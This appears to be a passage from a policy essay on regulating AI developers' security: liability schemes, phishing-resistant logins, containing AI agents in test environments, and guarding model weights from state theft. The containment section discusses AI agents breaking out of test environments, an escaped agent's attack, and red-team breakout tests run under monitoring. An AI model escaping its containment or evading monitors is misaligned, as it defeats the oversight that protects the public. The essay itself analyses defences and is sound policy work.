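As an invented example, suppose openness costs $2 million, a safe company expects damages of $10 million, and a risky one $100 million. If the auditor has a 50% chance of exposing the risky company, the penalty must exceed $196 million to stop it from posing as safe. With a penalty of $3 million, like the largest in Illinois, posing as safe would cost the risky company only $3.5 million on average.

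Fryer's scheme also depends on victims collecting damages. If thefts of weights usually stay secret and victims recover only 2% of their losses, expected damages fall to $200,000 for the safe company and $2 million for the risky one. Even the safe company would then choose liability over paying $2 million for openness, so the regulator would learn nothing from the companies' choices. The scheme is better suited to visible harm, such as an attack by an escaped agent.

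Some companies also don't know how risky they are. OpenAI believed its test environment was highly isolated, so it might have chosen the audit in good faith. Ruinous penalties for honest mistakes would scare off such companies, so the largest penalties should apply to hiding a danger, not to failing to notice one.

### Strong login controls

Strong login controls meet nearly all the conditions for a mandate. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details) since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. Every frontier developer has staff who log in, the technology changes slowly, and an inspector can check the controls without much training. A developer saves little by leaving them out, so a modest fine should be enough.

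The main unstated assumption behind requiring security keys is that nobody can get around them. In 2023 hackers reportedly broke into the casino company MGM Resorts after phoning its help desk and pretending to be an employee. A good mandate would therefore cover how staff replace a lost key, as well as old accounts and accounts that only software uses. It should require a login that resists phishing without naming a product. An auditor could then spend an afternoon trying to persuade the help desk to reset an employee's login.

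### Containing AI agents

A detailed mandate is much less suitable for containing AI agents, because developers build their test environments differently and a barrier that contained one model may not contain the next. But a regulator can partly measure how well containment works by having testers try to break out of the environment. This favours a performance-based rule, backed by a duty on developers to write and follow an assurance case.

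The testers need to be at least as capable as the agents, which probably means using the developer's strongest model. That makes the test dangerous, so the developer should run it inside a second barrier with every monitor on, and repeat it before giving a more capable model the same freedom.

Two specific rules would still be worthwhile. Developers should monitor every internal test, and they should pause a test after any forbidden connection until someone independent of the project has reviewed it. Both rules would remain useful as models change, though the second would cause many needless delays if false alarms were common.

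### Protecting weights from states

Defences against states meet the fewest of the conditions under which regulation is likely to improve security. Experts disagree about what works, attackers adapt, and a successful theft may never be detected. If the government had only a 5% chance of detecting a theft, it would have to fine the company more than $800 million to outweigh a $40 million saving on security. Regulators therefore need to check defences directly and penalise companies that leave them weak.

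A mandate can be justified even when experts disagree, because the possible losses are so large. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of being stolen by a state, and the theft would cost the public $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A measure with a 20% chance of halving that risk is worth $100 million a year. Requiring it would be reasonable if it cost $50 million a year, including the cost of delayed research, but not if it cost $150 million.

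These probabilities would be little better than guesses, so the government should try to improve them before imposing an expensive measure on everyone. It could pay one or two developers to install the measure, and have skilled teams attack their systems before and after. A different team should carry out the second attack, since the first would already know how to get in. National security agencies should help design both the measure and the attacks, because they know things about foreign spies that no company does.

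A regulator also needs the power to act on the results of security tests. If a government team copies a model's weights in a test, the regulator should be able to order immediate repairs and limit who can use the weights until a new test attack fails. A fine won't protect the weights from a foreign team that could copy them a week later.
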